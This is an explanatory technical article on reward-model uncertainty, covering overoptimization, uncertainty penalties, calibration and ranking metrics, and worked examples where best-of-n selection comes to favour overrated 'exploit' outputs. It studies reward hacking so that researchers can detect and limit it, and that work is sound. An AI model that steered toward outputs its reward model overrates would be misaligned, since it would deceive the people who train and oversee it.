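# Calibrated on average, wrong where it counts: reward-model uncertainty on the outputs a policy exploits

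## What is reward-model uncertainty, and how is it used to restrain a policy?

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human judgments to score outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, summaries or a robot's movements. Developers use the scores in place of human judgments to improve a policy, the system that produces the outputs. This requires far fewer human judgments than having a person assess every attempt. But the scores contain errors, and a policy trained hard to get high scores tends to produce outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

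Reward-model uncertainty is an estimate of how far off each of the model's scores may be. A common method is to subtract a multiple of this uncertainty from the score before optimizing the policy, so that a high but uncertain score counts for less.

### Learning to score from a few judgments

For language models the judgments are usually comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses and marks the better one, often a much easier job than writing an ideal response, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r̂(x, y) for the predicted reward of response y. Then the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ is

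P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of −log σ(r̂ of the preferred response − r̂ of the other). In practice, developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number.

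The formula depends only on the difference between scores. Adding 5 to every score for a given prompt would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't determine where zero lies. This matters when the scores of several reward models are combined.

In robotics the judgments are more often direct scores on a small set of recorded episodes. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, used a simulated robot arm and about 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four tasks. In one version, between 16 and 47 episodes per task had labels marking the moments when the task was solved. In another, 181 to 371 episodes were labelled only as having succeeded at some point. The reward model learned from these labels and then filled in rewards for the recorded data. The policy learned from that data without any new trials,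 which is called offline reinforcement learning.

Both procedures end with a reward model scoring outputs that nobody has labelled. The true reward r* is the score an output deserves, and the error e = r̂ − r* is positive when the model overrates the output. Nobody observes e on an unlabelled output. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that, in the robotics-style setting, plain regression on the labelled data can overestimate the rewards of the unlabelled data and so harm the policy learned from them.

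### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the starting policy π0 and keeps the one with the highest r̂, leaving the policy's parameters unchanged. Larger n means stronger optimization. Researchers usually measure its strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π0) over the outputs of the optimized policy π, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. Many papers give the KL divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula is only an upper bound. If π0 has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence can't exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69, however large n gets. The formula is close for long texts,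 where the same output rarely appears twice in the sample.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, in many small steps that make high-scoring outputs more likely. To keep it from wandering too far, developers usually subtract a KL penalty with some weight τ and maximize

average r̂ − τ · KL(π ‖ π0).

The exact solution multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r̂/τ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Since r̂ = r* + e, this factor equals exp(r*/τ) · exp(e/τ), so a positive error e raises an output's probability as much as an equal amount of true reward r*. If two outputs have the same true reward and starting probability, but one is scored correctly and the other is overrated by 1, the overrated one becomes about 7 times as likely as the other at τ = 0.5 and about 22,000 times as likely at τ = 0.1.

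What this does to true reward was first measured carefully by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human. It labelled comparisons, smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) learned from those, and policies then optimized the smaller models while the gold model kept track of the truth. The predicted reward kept climbing, whereas the gold reward rose at first and later fell. This rise and fall is overoptimization. For best-of-n, with d the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

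R(d) = d(a − b·d)

with a and b fitted constants, which puts the peak at d = a/(2b). They chose this form from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then held up in a test with n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

More labels move the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each M they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. This maximum grew linearly with √log M, which increases by only about 40% over that five-hundredfold range. Their theoretical analysis, in a simplified setting where true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve, suggests that the KL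 divergence one can allow should grow roughly like log M.

The KL penalty is therefore useful but indiscriminate. It grows as the policy moves away from π0, whether the policy moves toward outputs that are really better or toward outputs the reward model gets wrong. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, not on the size of the penalty, though they cautioned that this may be sensitive to the training settings. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds that moving away from π0 is desirable wherever the improvement is trustworthy. The uncertainty u is meant to identify where that is the case.

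### Label noise and limited data

A reward model's scores can be uncertain for two reasons. The first, called aleatoric uncertainty, is noise in the labels, which arises because people disagree and the same person may choose differently on another day. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%. More data gives a better estimate of this noise but doesn't remove it. The second, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from training on too few relevant labels, and adding more of them reduces it.

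Noise in an annotator's choice and disagreement between reward models can produce the same total variance. Suppose five reward models all give a 50% chance that an annotator will prefer y to y′. The variance of the annotator's choice is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and all of it is noise, because the models agree that the choice is a toss-up. Now suppose that, for another pair of responses, one of two models gives 90% and the other 10%. The average is again 50% and the total variance again 0.25, but only 0.09 is noise. The other 0.16 comes from the disagreement between the models, which indicates that they have learned too little about this pair.

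Lack of data is usually the more worrying of the two sources for restraining a policy, because optimization moves the policy toward outputs unlike the labelled ones. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods for reward models, attributes all uncertainty about the reward to limited data, because the standard Bradley–Terry assumptions place the noise entirely in the annotator's choice. Some other researchers assume that the reward is noisy too, and account for that in training.

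### Where u comes from

The uncertainty estimate usually comes from an ensemble of reward models trained on the same task with different random seeds, and sometimes on different samples of the data. The average of their scores serves as r̂ and the standard deviation as u. To save computation, the models in many ensembles share one large network and differ only in a small part added on top.

Dropout gets a similar effect from a single network by switching off a different random subset of its units each time it scores an output. The standard deviation of several such scores for the same output is u.

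A Bayesian last layer treats only the weights of the network's final layer as uncertain and keeps the rest of the network fixed. The network turns an output into a list of features z, and the uncertainty for that output is u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The matrix H adds up the feature differences between the responses in the training comparisons, so u is large when z points in a direction that those comparisons hardly covered.

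A reward model with a predicted variance gives a mean and a variance for each output and learns both from the labels. The variance mainly captures label noise, and nothing in training ensures that it will be high for an output unlike anything in the training data.

A formula similar to the Bayesian layer's applies to directly scored data, where the arithmetic is easy to follow. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) fits a linear reward model to a few labelled steps and uses it to score the rest. In the simplest case, each feature stands for one type of situation. With the paper's regularization weight set to 1, a type with m labels then gets u = 1/√(1 + m), which is 1 with no labels, 0.5 with three and 0.1 with ninety-nine. This u depends on the number of labels but not their values, so it would be the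 same even if every prediction had turned out badly wrong.

### Subtracting it

The uncertainty penalty replaces r̂ with r̂ − λu, where the weight λ sets how much caution to apply. Best-of-n then keeps the output with the highest penalized score. In reinforcement learning, the penalized score replaces r̂ in the objective, which usually keeps the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues write the penalized score into the recorded data before the policy learns from them.

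Eisenstein and colleagues test an ensemble's mean score minus one standard deviation. Coste and colleagues subtract λ times the variance from the mean, and they also try the minimum, the lowest score any member gives. Suppose three reward models score output A at 2.0, 2.2 and 0.6. The mean is 1.6. The standard deviation is 0.87, dividing by the number of models minus one as *RewardUQ* does, and the variance is 0.51, dividing by the number of models as Coste and colleagues do. Output B is duller, and its scores are closer together, at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.3.

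| Rule | Output A | Output B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| Mean − 1 × standard deviation | 0.73 | 1.30 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.35 | 1.40 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 1.30 |

The plain mean picks A, and the three cautious rules all pick B, though the variance rule does so only barely. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 multiplies the standard deviation by 10 but the variance by 100, so a λ tuned for the variance rule on one reward model may be badly off for another. The minimum needs no λ. It avoids overrating an output as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it, and it gets stricter as the ensemble grows, because the lowest of five scores tends to be lower than the lowest of three.

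This all assumes that the models share a zero point. If the third model scored every response to this prompt 1.5 too low, its 0.6 would be equivalent to a 2.1 on the shared scale, and the apparent disagreement about A would be an artifact of training. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. Models trained on direct scores don't need this correction.

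Whether the subtraction helps depends on the true reward, which is not available to the rules. If A's true reward is 0.6, the mean overrates it by 1.0 and the standard-deviation penalty removes 0.87 of that error. If A's true reward is 2.1, the third model was wrong and the penalty rejects a good output. If the three models score an output C at 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 but its true reward is 0.5, the mean is 1.6 too high. The standard deviation is only 0.1, so the penalty leaves an error of 1.5, and C beats both A and B under every rule in the table. A λ of 16 would cancel the error on C, but it would also take 14 points off A. Outputs like C do occur because ensemble members can share the same failures, as Eisenstein and colleagues and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) both note.

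In the linear model of Zhang and colleagues, a suitable penalty weight guarantees that the penalized reward is very unlikely to exceed the true reward anywhere. This guarantee requires the true reward to be linear in the chosen features, which no one can promise for human judgments of text. In general, optimization with the penalty multiplies an output's probability by exp((r* + e − λu)/τ). Between two outputs with equal true reward and equal starting probability, the policy will favour the one with the larger e − λu. Whether the penalty stops exploitation therefore depends on how u varies with e across outputs.

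## What is the difference between calibrated, sharp and discriminating uncertainty?

An uncertainty estimate u can be good in three separate ways. It is calibrated if errors are as large as u implies, on average over some set of outputs. It is sharp if u is small, and discriminating if u is larger on the outputs with larger errors. An estimate can have any one of these properties without the other two. A penalty depends heavily on discrimination, because subtracting λu from the reward changes which outputs the policy favours only where u differs between them.

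### Calibration of preference probabilities

Take all the comparisons in which a reward model gives y a 70% chance of being preferred. If annotators choose y in 70% of them, and the same holds at every other level, the model's preference probabilities are calibrated. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort n comparisons into bins by predicted probability, with n_m comparisons in bin m. Then

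ECE = Σ (n_m/n) · |share preferred in bin m − average predicted probability in bin m|.

Suppose the predicted probability is 90% for half the comparisons, but the predicted outcome occurs in only 80% of them. For the other half, the predicted probability is 60% and the predicted outcome occurs in 60%. The ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05.

The order of the two responses in a comparison is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* counts every comparison twice, once in each order and with opposite labels. Exactly half the labels in the doubled set are therefore positive. A reward model that gives every response the same score assigns a preference probability of 50% to every comparison, so its ECE is zero, even though its scores could be any distance from the true rewards.

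A less artificial problem arises at large score gaps, where the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly flat. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 5 and the model predicts a gap of 10. Annotators prefer the better response 99.3% of the time, while the model predicts 99.995%. The model overstates the gap by 5 units, but its probability is off by only 0.7 percentage points. A calibrated preference probability therefore puts no useful limit on how far r̂ may be from r*.

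The ECE doesn't include the uncertainty u, so *RewardUQ* puts bounds r̂ ± βu around each score, where β is a fixed multiplier, and turns them into bounds on the preference probability. The upper bound for y over y′ combines the highest plausible score for y with the lowest plausible score for y′. A second calibration error measures how far the actual shares fall outside these bounds. This error doesn't penalize wide bounds, so it is zero whenever they are wide enough to include every share.

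### Calibration of scalar rewards

Testing u directly requires values of r*, which in experiments come from a gold reward model, a verifier or fresh labels. One test is interval coverage. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation u, r* should lie within r̂ ± 0.674u for 50% of outputs, within r̂ ± u for 68% and within r̂ ± 1.645u for 90%.

A finer version checks one end of the interval at a time. For each level p, let C(p) be the share of outputs whose true reward r* falls below the predicted p-quantile, the value it should fall below with probability p. Calibration requires C(p) = p. *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* (Foldager, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) averages (C(p) − p)² over 20 evenly spaced levels. The low levels concern overrated outputs. At p = 0.05 the quantile is r̂ − 1.645u, and r* falls below it exactly when e exceeds 1.645u, which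 should happen for 5% of outputs.

Variance matching requires only that the average of e²/u² be 1, which is a weaker condition than full coverage. For example, if u is 1 for all ten outputs, nine have no error and the tenth has an error of 3.16, the average is 1. But r̂ ± u contains the true reward for 90% of the outputs instead of 68%. If the reference labels are noisy, the noise adds to the measured error in both tests, and a u that measures only the lack of data will look too small.

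All these quantities are averages over whatever outputs the researcher tests. Calibration within groups of outputs is a stricter demand, discussed later.

### Sharpness

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define sharpness as the concentration of the predictive distributions and advise making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes.

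A simulation of 10,000 forecasts illustrates the difference. For each forecast, μ is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome from a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and gives the correct distribution. A climatological forecaster ignores μ and always gives the long-run distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. An unfocused forecaster mixes the correct distribution with a copy shifted up or down by 1. Hamill's forecaster, named after a meteorologist's example, picks at random between three forecasts: one half a unit too high, one half a unit too low and one too wide.

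| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |

The four forecasters' intervals have nearly the same coverage, but the climatological forecaster's are 41% wider than they need to be. The ideal forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and it is the sharpest of the four because its predictions are better centred. However, its intervals all have the same width, so the width can't be used to identify which forecasts will have larger errors.

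If a reward model's scores r̂ are fixed, calibrated uncertainty can become sharper only by varying with the errors. Suppose half the outputs have errors of about 0.2 and the other half about 1.4. The average squared error is (0.04 + 1.96)/2 = 1, so a constant u = 1 satisfies variance matching. Setting u to 0.2 on the first half and 1.4 on the second also satisfies it, but lowers the average u to 0.8. This is an improvement because u now separates the accurate scores from the inaccurate ones. A lower average is meaningful only if u stays calibrated, since dividing any u by ten also makes it sharper.

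A preference probability is sharp when it is close to 0 or 1. *RewardUQ* found that smaller models gave probabilities bunched around 50%, although the ECE stayed below 0.1 for both model sizes it examined in detail.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration and the ability to separate cases together. For N forecasts p of a yes-or-no event y (1 if it happens, 0 if not), it is the average of (p − y)², and lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Group the cases by forecast value, so that group k has n_k cases, all with forecast P_k, and the event happens in a share f_k of them. Let f be the share over all cases. Then

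Brier score = reliability − resolution + base uncertainty, where

reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − P_k)²,

resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − f)²,

base uncertainty = f(1 − f).

Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is high when different forecasts are followed by different outcomes. Base uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster.

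The example below adapts one from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026). A reward model scores ten long and ten short answers, and seriously overrates nine of the long ones and one of the short ones. Four forecasters give each answer a probability of being seriously overrated, based on length alone.

| Forecast for long / short answers | Reliability | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
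| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% / 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 10% / 90% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between answers. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the same warning about a model that assigns one average probability to everything. The 60/40 forecast is miscalibrated but separates the answers as well as the 90/10 forecast does. The 10/90 forecast is backwards but has the same resolution as those two, because resolution measures how well a forecast separates the cases, regardless of direction. A penalty also needs the direction to be right, because one built on the 10/90 forecast would push the policy toward the long answers that the model overrates.

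In practice, forecasts rarely have identical values, so researchers group nearby values into bins. Siegert notes that the three parts then no longer add up exactly to the original Brier score, because the formulas use each bin's average forecast instead of the individual forecasts.

### Discrimination

The Spearman correlation measures whether u puts outputs in the same order as their errors. Rank the N outputs by u and again by the size of the error |e|, and let d be the difference between an output's two ranks. Without ties,

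Spearman = 1 − 6 Σd² / (N(N² − 1)),

which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and near 0 for unrelated ones.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well u flags outputs with large errors, meaning errors above a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen output with a large error has a higher u than a randomly chosen output without one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5. In the example with long and short answers, AUROC is 0.90 for both the 90/10 and the 60/40 forecasts, 0.50 for the constant forecast and 0.10 for the backwards one.

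The risk–coverage curve comes from selective prediction, where only the outputs with the lowest u are kept. Coverage is the share c of outputs kept, and selective risk is the average loss on them (*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, 2024). The loss can be |e|, or 1 for a large error and 0 otherwise. If u ranks outputs well by their loss, the risk is low at small coverage and rises as outputs with higher u are added. The area under the curve (AURC) averages the risk over all coverages, and lower is better.

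Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, criticized the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) for giving far too much weight to failures with low uncertainty. Such a failure enters the average early, when few other outputs dilute it. With ten outputs, a failure at the most confident position adds 0.29 to the AURC and one at the least confident position adds 0.01. The AURC, where lower is better, can therefore improve while the ranking, as measured by AUROC, gets worse. If two failures are at positions 1 and 10, counting from the most confident, the AURC is 0.30 and the AUROC is 0.50. If they are at positions 4 and 6 instead, the AURC improves to 0.17, but the AUROC drops to 0.44.

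Their alternative, the AUGRC, divides the losses on kept outputs by the total number of outputs instead of the number kept. Each step a failure moves then counts equally, and in this example the AUGRC rises from 0.11 to 0.12, correctly registering the worse ranking. For yes-or-no failures, with a the share of predictions that are correct, it satisfies

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

for large samples. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence measures on six image datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one comparison a few confident failures reversed the order of two methods, and the images behind those failures were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Human preference labels are noisy as well, so this is a reason for care with reward models. However, an overrated output with low u is exactly the kind that a penalty fails to catch, so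 extra weight on confident failures is less clearly a flaw here than in image classification.

*RewardUQ* calls a preference prediction confident if the score intervals of the two responses don't overlap. In its simplest form, its ranking score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident. The uncertainty methods it tested had similar calibration, partly because the researchers had discarded settings whose calibration errors exceeded fixed limits on validation data. The methods' ranking scores varied with the model size, the training data and the starting model, and no method was consistently best.

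These metrics also depend on which outputs are ranked against each other. Best-of-n compares responses to a single prompt. If u is higher for harder prompts but identical for all responses to the same prompt, it may correlate well with the errors over a whole dataset without ever changing which response is chosen. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured a similar gap for quality scores, using GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing responses by score achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. The paper didn't study uncertainty estimates, but their overall and within-prompt correlations can differ for the same reason.

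### Two estimates on ten outputs

The table shows ten responses to one prompt, ordered by predicted reward. One uncertainty estimate is 1 for every response. The other is |e|/10, which ranks the responses correctly by error size but is ten times too small. No real method could produce this second estimate, since it is computed from the errors.

| Output | r̂ | r* | e | Constant u | Small u | r̂ − 10 × small u |
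| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | +1.4 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.6 | +0.7 | 1 | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | +0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | +0.4 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
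| 10 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.15 | −1.0 |

On the metrics, the two estimates are near opposites:

| Metric | Constant u | Small u |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average u (lower is sharper) | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Average of e²/u² (should be 1) | 1 | 100 |
| r* within r̂ ± 0.674u (should be 50%) | 50% | 0% |
| r* within r̂ ± 1.645u (should be 90%) | 90% | 0% |
| Spearman correlation with \|e\| | undefined, no ranking | 1.00 |
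| AUROC for \|e\| above 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AURC, with \|e\| as the loss | 0.80 | 0.39 |

The constant u passes every calibration test but has no effect as a penalty. Subtracting λ from all ten scores leaves output 1, whose true reward is 1.0, ranked first for any λ. The penalty also has no effect in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because it multiplies every output's weight by the same factor, exp(−λ/τ), which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

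The small u fails every calibration test. At λ = 1 it makes little difference, and output 1 still has the highest penalized score, 2.8. But at λ = 10, the penalized score of each overrated output equals its true reward. Output 4 then scores highest, and the true reward of the chosen output rises from 1.0 to 1.9.

Even with this perfect ranking, the penalty can push down a good output. Output 10 is the best, but the model underrates it by 1.5, and the penalty lowers its score by another 1.5. The small u ranks errors by size, whereas exploitation depends on their sign. Its Spearman correlation with the signed error e is only 0.15.

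### Recalibration keeps the ranking

Recalibration usually passes every u through one increasing function g fitted to held-out errors. If g is strictly increasing, this can't improve the ranking, because for any two outputs i and j, u_i < u_j exactly when g(u_i) < g(u_j). Every output keeps its rank, and ties remain ties. The errors don't change either, because recalibrating u doesn't change r̂.

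The Spearman correlation uses only the two sets of ranks, so it stays the same. AUROC uses only which output in each pair has the higher u, so it stays the same too. The risk–coverage curve is also unchanged, because the outputs with the lowest u at each coverage are the same as before.

This kind of recalibration can reduce Murphy's reliability term to zero without changing resolution. In the earlier example, mapping 60% to 90% and 40% to 10% does this, and resolution stays at 0.16. The weather-forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert also note that statistical correction can repair reliability but not resolution. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty scores for language models that call external programs, concludes that recalibration changes where to set a threshold on a score but not which score is preferable.

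The proof covers only strictly increasing functions of u itself, which excludes several common methods. Isotonic regression fits a function that never decreases but may have flat steps, which turn different values into ties. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that this leaves AUROC unchanged except for how ties are handled. Ties can matter a good deal in practice. Landesberg's judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so two thirds of the comparisons between similar responses were tied and the choice was random. Histogram binning replaces each value with the average outcome in its bin, which changes the order if a higher bin has a lower average than one below it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) cites evidence that this consistently lowers AUROC.

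Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores for all the options by one constant. With three or more options, this can change how cases rank by confidence, because confidence depends on every option's score, but *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) finds that it rarely does. With two responses, confidence depends only on the gap between their scores, so the ranking stays the same.

### What λ can absorb

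The penalty uses only the product λu, so if u is wrong by the same factor everywhere, λ can compensate exactly, as λ = 10 did for the small u above. Finding that factor requires outputs with known true rewards. Such factors are common in practice. *RewardUQ* set its bounds at r̂ ± 2u for an ensemble and r̂ ± 0.5u for a Bayesian last layer, so the same λ need not mean the same caution for both. If u is too large by a fixed amount b on every response to a prompt, the penalty subtracts an extra λb from each, which doesn't change the choice.

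When the scale of u is distorted, there can be no single λ that works well for every output, even if u ranks their errors perfectly. Suppose three outputs have errors of 0.5, 2 and 8, while u levels off and gives 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. Setting λ = 1 leaves an error of 7 on the third output, but the λ = 8 needed to cancel that error subtracts 4 points from the first, whose error was only 0.5. An increasing recalibration function could help by stretching the top of the scale. This would change which outputs score highest after the penalty without changing the Spearman correlation or AUROC, so a good ranking score alone doesn't guarantee a usable penalty.

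λ also can't correct a scale error that differs between kinds of output. Suppose u is right for familiar outputs and ten times too small for unfamiliar ones. A familiar output with an error of 0.3 has u = 0.3, and an unfamiliar one with an error of 2 has u = 0.2. Cancelling the larger error takes λ = 10, which subtracts 3 from the familiar output, far more than its error of 0.3. The same problem arose with output C in the earlier three-model example. Here u also ranks the two outputs in the wrong order, so applying the same increasing function to both values of u can't correct the error either.

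## How can uncertainty be right on average and wrong on the outputs a policy finds?

A held-out test of uncertainty weights each output by about how often the starting policy π0 produces it. Optimization shifts those frequencies toward outputs with high predicted rewards, even if the reward model and its uncertainty stay the same. Suppose π0 produces a badly overrated output once in a thousand tries. Such outputs hardly affect the held-out average, but if their predicted rewards are high enough, best-of-n with n = 1,000 will return one 63% of the time.

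### How selection changes the weights

Take the shortfall of a penalty, s = e − λu where that is positive and zero elsewhere. This is the part of an overrating that the penalty fails to remove. Let ε be its average over π0. Its average over the optimized policy π is the residual exploitation, and

average of s over π = average of w · s over π0, with w(y) = π(y)/π0(y).

The ratio w is how many times more often π produces the output than π0 does. For best-of-n, Beirami and colleagues derive the exact probabilities. Let F be the chance that a single draw from π0 scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability Fⁿ, and all of them score strictly lower with probability (F⁻)ⁿ. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-n therefore returns y with probability

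π(y) = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

Since F − F⁻ = π0(y), dividing by π0(y) gives

w(y) = Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²F⁻ + … + (F⁻)ⁿ⁻¹.

This sum has n terms, each at most 1, so w is at most n. A shorter argument also covers ties. Best-of-n can return y only if at least one of the n draws is y, and the probability of that is at most n · π0(y).

An average shortfall of ε under π0 can therefore grow to at most nε after selection. The same bound applies to the share of intervals that miss the true reward. If 95% intervals miss 5% of the time under π0, they may miss up to 50% of the time on the chosen outputs at n = 10. From n = 20 onward, the bound is at least 100%, so held-out coverage no longer guarantees any coverage on the chosen outputs.

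When each output is unlikely, as with long texts, w is close to nFⁿ⁻¹. At n = 10, the highest-scoring outputs become 10 times as frequent, outputs at the 90th percentile about 4 times as frequent, and outputs at the median about one-fiftieth as frequent. The bound nε is therefore nearly exact only if the shortfall is confined to the highest-scoring outputs and these are so rare that n draws seldom include two of them. If the shortfall is unrelated to the score, its average stays at ε for every n. The bound also becomes useless for large n, because it keeps growing even after overrated outputs make up everything the policy returns.

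At n = 1,000, some outputs become nearly 1,000 times as frequent, but the KL divergence is at most 5.9, which makes the change look modest.

### A bound from the mean square

A second bound has a smaller factor. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of w · s is at most the root mean square of w times the root mean square of s. For best-of-n with individually unlikely outputs, F is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under π0, so the average of w² is the integral of n²F²ⁿ⁻², which equals n²/(2n − 1). Hence

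average of s over π ≤ n/√(2n − 1) · (root mean square of s over π0).

The factor is 2.3 at n = 10, 7.1 at n = 100 and 22.4 at n = 1,000, and it grows like √(n/2). The true factor is smaller if some outputs are likely or tied. But the root mean square of s is larger than its average, and when shortfalls are very rare and very large, it is so much larger that nε is the smaller of the two bounds. The mean-square bound is exact only if s rises with the score in proportion to Fⁿ⁻¹, and both bounds can exceed the largest shortfall of any output.

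Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the same inequality to bound how much true reward best-of-n loses compared with a good reference policy. One term of the bound shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The other grows like √n times the root-mean-square error under π0. They also construct cases in which best-of-n loses about that much, because of responses that are improbable under π0 and appear only when n is large. In practice nobody knows the n at which the losses start to outweigh the gains, and it can differ from prompt to prompt.

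*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds the loss using the largest error instead of the mean-square error, so the bound stays finite as n grows. This is an improvement if all the errors are moderate, but an enormous error on a single output makes the bound enormous.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, w has no upper limit like n. It is proportional to exp(r̂/τ), so halving τ squares the ratio of w for a high-scoring output to w for a low-scoring one.

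### A constructed population

The numbers in this example are invented to make the arithmetic easy. Of the outputs π0 produces, 99.9% are ordinary. Their predicted rewards r̂ follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their errors follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, whatever the predicted reward. The other 0.1% are exploits, with r̂ = 5 and r* = −3, so their error e is 8.

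Model A assigns u = 0.5 to every output. Its 95% intervals are r̂ ± 0.98, which contain the true reward for 95% of the ordinary outputs and none of the exploits. Overall coverage is 0.999 × 95% = 94.9%, so few researchers would look further. Variance matching is slightly better at catching the problem, because the average of e²/u² is about a quarter too high if the labelled sample contains any exploits.

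An ordinary output scores above 5 only about once in 3.5 million draws, so best-of-n almost always returns an exploit if it draws one. The chance of drawing at least one in n draws is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If it draws none, it returns the highest-scoring ordinary output, whose true reward equals its predicted reward on average.

| n | Chance of returning an exploit | Average r̂ of the chosen output | Average r* of the chosen output | Model A's 95% intervals that contain r* |
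| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 94.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 86.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −0.7 | 34.9% |

The true reward peaks at about 2.0 near n = 70 and then falls, while the predicted reward keeps rising. Someone who checked coverage only up to n = 10 would see it drop by less than one percentage point.

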